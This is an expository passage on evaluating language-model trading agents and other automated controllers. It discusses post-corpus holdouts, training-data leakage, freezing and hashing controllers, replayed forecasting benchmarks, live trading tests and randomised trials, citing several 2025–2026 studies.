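MohammadpourAzari and colleagues kept the first failure as their main result and labelled everything after it exploratory. If Follow had won, its score would have been the better of two attempts on the same holdout, and reporting only that attempt would have made it look like a successful test.

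When a test uses new stocks but the same dates as the search, a fall in interest rates can lift both the new stocks and those used in the search. A language model whose training data covers 2022 may also have learned what happened to the new stocks that year.

### A strict post-corpus holdout

The test data must be newer than everything that shaped the controller, so that the controller cannot rely on remembered outcomes. Researchers mostly use the terms "post-cutoff", "prospective" or "live" evaluation, and "post-corpus" is not an established term. A post-cutoff test can be much less strict than a test that meets this requirement.

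*TradingMoE* (2026), which describes a language-model trading system, shows the difference between post-cutoff and post-corpus tests. In one test, the system paper-traded from April to June 2026 using a model released in March. This test was post-corpus if the researchers left the whole system unchanged for the three months. In another, they ran the system on 2025 cryptocurrency prices using a model released in September 2024. This test was post-cutoff because the model could not have been trained on 2025 data. It was not post-corpus, because the researchers had also evaluated the system on those prices with a newer model, so its design could still reflect what happened that year. The system beat the selected rivals in both tests, though three months are enough to confirm only a very large edge.

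A strict post-corpus holdout has six steps.

1. *Date every part of the corpus and take the latest date.* Suppose a language model's training text ends in February and its vendor last fine-tuned it in April. The designer last changed the prompt on 12 June, after a backtest, and last added documents to the search index on 20 June. The test cannot start before 21 June, four months after the model's cutoff. What the designer knows about the market counts too, up to the day she stops making changes.
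2. *Freeze the controller and fingerprint it.* The code, prompt, settings and model version must all stay the same. The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If she gives the hash to someone else before the test, that person can later confirm that she tested the version she froze.
3. *Fix the metric, the length of the test and the pass mark.* The √years rule gives a minimum length. For example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years before its *t*-statistic averages 2.
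4. *Block later information from retrieval.* The controller may see each price or document only as it stood at the time of the decision.
5. *Score the controller once* and report the result, whatever it is.
6. *After any change, start again on newer data.* The designer has now seen the old holdout, so it belongs to the corpus of the next version.

Dating the corpus is hard because a vendor's stated cutoff may not match the model's actual knowledge. The stated date can also be unclear. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives both June and July 2025 as the cutoff for the same Claude model. A designer can test the model's memory directly. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods, without giving it any data. For 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its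 cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

A designer cannot fully freeze a commercial model that runs on the vendor's computers. FutureSearch warns that a vendor could add newer facts through a minor update, although it has never seen this in its own tests. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) attributes this to details of the hardware, the arithmetic and the way the vendor groups requests.

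Wang's benchmark deals with part of this problem by storing every reply from the model and the hashes of the data files, so anyone can recompute a score without calling the model again. Gencay also published hashes, which let other researchers check that their market data is equivalent. But stored replies record only one run. When Wang repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the return differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. A designer should therefore start several copies at once and decide beforehand how to combine their results.

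Small timing errors can invalidate the fourth step. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07 per cent when the backtest released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening. The apparent profit came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first backtest treated as known at the close.

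Wang's benchmark checks for such leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If this changes any of the agent's inputs up to that day, later information has leaked. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days on which the agent made decisions, but when the days were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

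### The cost of waiting for new data

New data accumulate only in real time, so detecting a weak effect takes many years. PROMOTE could take nine years to detect even a large edge.

A new period may also differ from the ones that follow. Wang ran agents based on six language models through three American markets. In the rising market of 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In the falling market of 2022, every model lost less on average than the fund did. The results differed because the agents kept much of their money in cash, which helps when prices fall and hurts when they rise, not because they chose shares better in 2022.

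A designer can reduce this effect by subtracting the return from exposure to the whole market and to common styles, such as growth shares. What remains is called *alpha*. None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3 per cent a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1. This is evidence against a large edge in these agents. However, a single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7 points, so one year of data could not have confirmed a moderate edge.

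New language models come out before these tests can finish. In *Time Travel is Cheating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as traders in March and April 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By August, Yu, Li and You (2025) were testing GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in *LiveTradeBench*. A designer who began a four-year test in April would soon have wanted to replace the model, which would have meant starting the test again.

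She could instead freeze the procedure for updating the controller. For example, she might switch to the vendor's newest model every January and change nothing else, including the prompt. The test then covers the whole sequence of models. It can show whether the procedure makes money on average, but not whether the latest model does.

Even a long post-corpus holdout says nothing about the world's response if it replays recorded data.

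### Replayed forecasts and live tournaments

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tries to get faster results by replaying questions whose answers are already known. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,907 such questions. For each one, the forecasting agent can search only a fixed collection of web pages saved before the answer was known. A complete run takes hours and costs about $2,000, whereas evaluating a change in a live tournament takes months.

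Every version answers the same questions, so FutureSearch can compare two versions question by question. Its system beat the strongest single-model agent in the comparison by 0.010 points on a score similar to the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. A live tournament has only a few hundred questions per season. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 300 questions it would be about 0.007.

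FutureSearch reports that replayed rankings track live ones but gives no correlation. It also reports that the system with the best replay score, after some changes for live use, ranked first among 163 bots in a 2026 tournament run by Metaculus. This is useful evidence because another organisation scored the live forecasts. However, it covers only one system, and that system faced different competitors in the two rankings: agents built on single models in the replay, and other teams' bots in the tournament.

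FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the final test. The benchmark also becomes less reliable for newer models, because a question is post-corpus only for models trained before its answer became public. Models trained later may have learned the answer.

FutureSearch has also published a prospective investment record. In August 2025 its agents forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, and it built a paper portfolio that bought the shares they rated undervalued and bet against those they rated overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 26.6 per cent, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. Over nine months, that ratio gives a *t*-statistic of about 2.7, which would be strong evidence for a single strategy fixed in advance, but FutureSearch does not say whether it fixed the portfolio's rules before seeing any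 returns. A paper portfolio also does not show what real orders would have cost.

### Live tests of language-model traders

Most live tests of language-model traders are shadow runs, which use current prices and news but simulate the trades. These runs can reveal practical faults that don't appear in a backtest. In Li and colleagues' DeepFund test, for example, 21 of 1,080 trading decisions failed because of errors, and the system held its existing position instead.

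DeepFund covered 24 trading days, during which new American tariffs unsettled the market. Eight of the nine models lost money. Seven of the nine did better than the S&P 500, which fell 6.9 per cent, but eight did worse than the buy-and-hold return that the researchers calculated for each model. The one model that made a profit, Grok 3 mini, started with about 60 per cent of its money in cash.

Part of this test may not have been live. The trading period began on 17 March, but Li and colleagues list April release dates for four of the nine models. Unless they had early access to those four, they must have replayed the first weeks for them. Those weeks would still fall after the stated cutoffs of three of the four models, but the fourth has none.

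LiveTradeBench ran 21 models for 50 trading days in 2025, on American shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Yu and colleagues compared the results with scores from LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. They concluded that general ability does not carry over to trading, but with 21 models neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

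The trading results were also too noisy to reveal much skill. Over 50 days a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2, and the 21 ratios for shares ranged only from 0.6 to 2.6. With scores this noisy, one would expect a correlation near zero even if better models were somewhat better traders. The differences between models are less noisy than the individual ratios because the models held many of the same shares, but each model was tested over only one short period.

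*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports another live test, which lasted two months. Changing the agent's design affected the results more than changing its language model, so a ranking of trading agents is not necessarily a ranking of their models.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) ran 14 methods in both a backtest and paper trading over the same market period. Returns differed by up to 26 percentage points between the two, but 10 of the 14 methods did better in paper trading. Because both tests covered the same period, a change in the market cannot explain the differences. Delays are a possible cause, since trades missed their intended times by about three minutes for language-model methods and nearly nine minutes for trading agents. However, larger execution differences did not go with larger differences in return. Random variation between runs of the same model could also have contributed.

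Trading with real money has not produced better results so far. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two systems. In the first, 3,505 agents, all using the same Qwen model, traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. The second, which consisted mostly of paper accounts, lost money and did worse than its benchmark of retail traders. Neither system showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and this negative result is more credible because it comes from the laboratory that built them both. The first system traded only 12 tokens, so thousands of similar agents could have moved the prices they paid, an effect that paper trading leaves out.

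### Randomised live trials

A live result alone does not show what the old controller would have done in the same conditions. A randomised trial solves this by running both controllers at once. In the Puffer trial, for example, a change in internet speeds would have affected viewers of every streaming controller alike. A randomised trial can also measure the goal directly, for instance by counting hotel bookings instead of clicks.

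The comparison fails if one group affects the other, as with two controllers that trade the same stock. For example, if two advertising controllers spend from the same customer's budget, the faster one leaves less money for the other. A designer can prevent this by giving each controller a separate part of the budget. Joy (2025) reports in *How DoorDash Ads keep consumers first with budget A/B experimentation* that standard A/B tests did not suit DoorDash's marketplace, and that its advertising team adopted a budget-based method instead.

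Even with separate budgets, the two controllers may still interact by bidding for the same advertising space. A trial on 1 per cent of customers also cannot show how rival advertisers would respond if the new controller handled every customer. The designer can increase the new controller's share of customers in stages and check whether its advantage shrinks.

### Backtests as a filter for live experiments

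Requiring good historical results before a live trial could keep new ideas from being tried. The review site Yelp (2026) raises this concern about its own backtests. Its advertising system divides each advertiser's budget between Yelp's own pages and a network of other sites. To test a change, Yelp replays past campaigns with its real budgeting and billing code and uses machine-learning models to predict how many clicks and enquiries each new budget would have produced. Yelp warns that relying too heavily on such simulations could favour changes that suit past data, "potentially limiting innovation".

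The risk is greatest for the most unusual plans. If Yelp has rarely sent 90 per cent of a restaurant's budget to outside sites, its models have few examples from which to predict the result. A poor score for such a plan may reflect a lack of data rather than a flaw in the plan.

Yelp uses backtests to choose candidates for live experiments and bases the final decision on the experiments' results. Testing everything live was impractical. Yelp ran its A/B tests on advertisers, and there are far fewer advertisers than users, so some effects were too small to detect. Each test took a month because most advertisers set monthly budgets, and a mistake could affect real customers. Yelp can backtest 25 versions without these problems, then run live tests on the few that look best.

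This answer is only partly convincing, because a good idea that the backtest rejects never reaches a live experiment. Ordinary replay would have rejected the tuned streaming controller whose video later froze less often for real viewers. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a designer can check for wrongly rejected versions by running small live trials of a few rejects chosen at random. If they do as well as the versions that passed, the backtest is not a useful filter.
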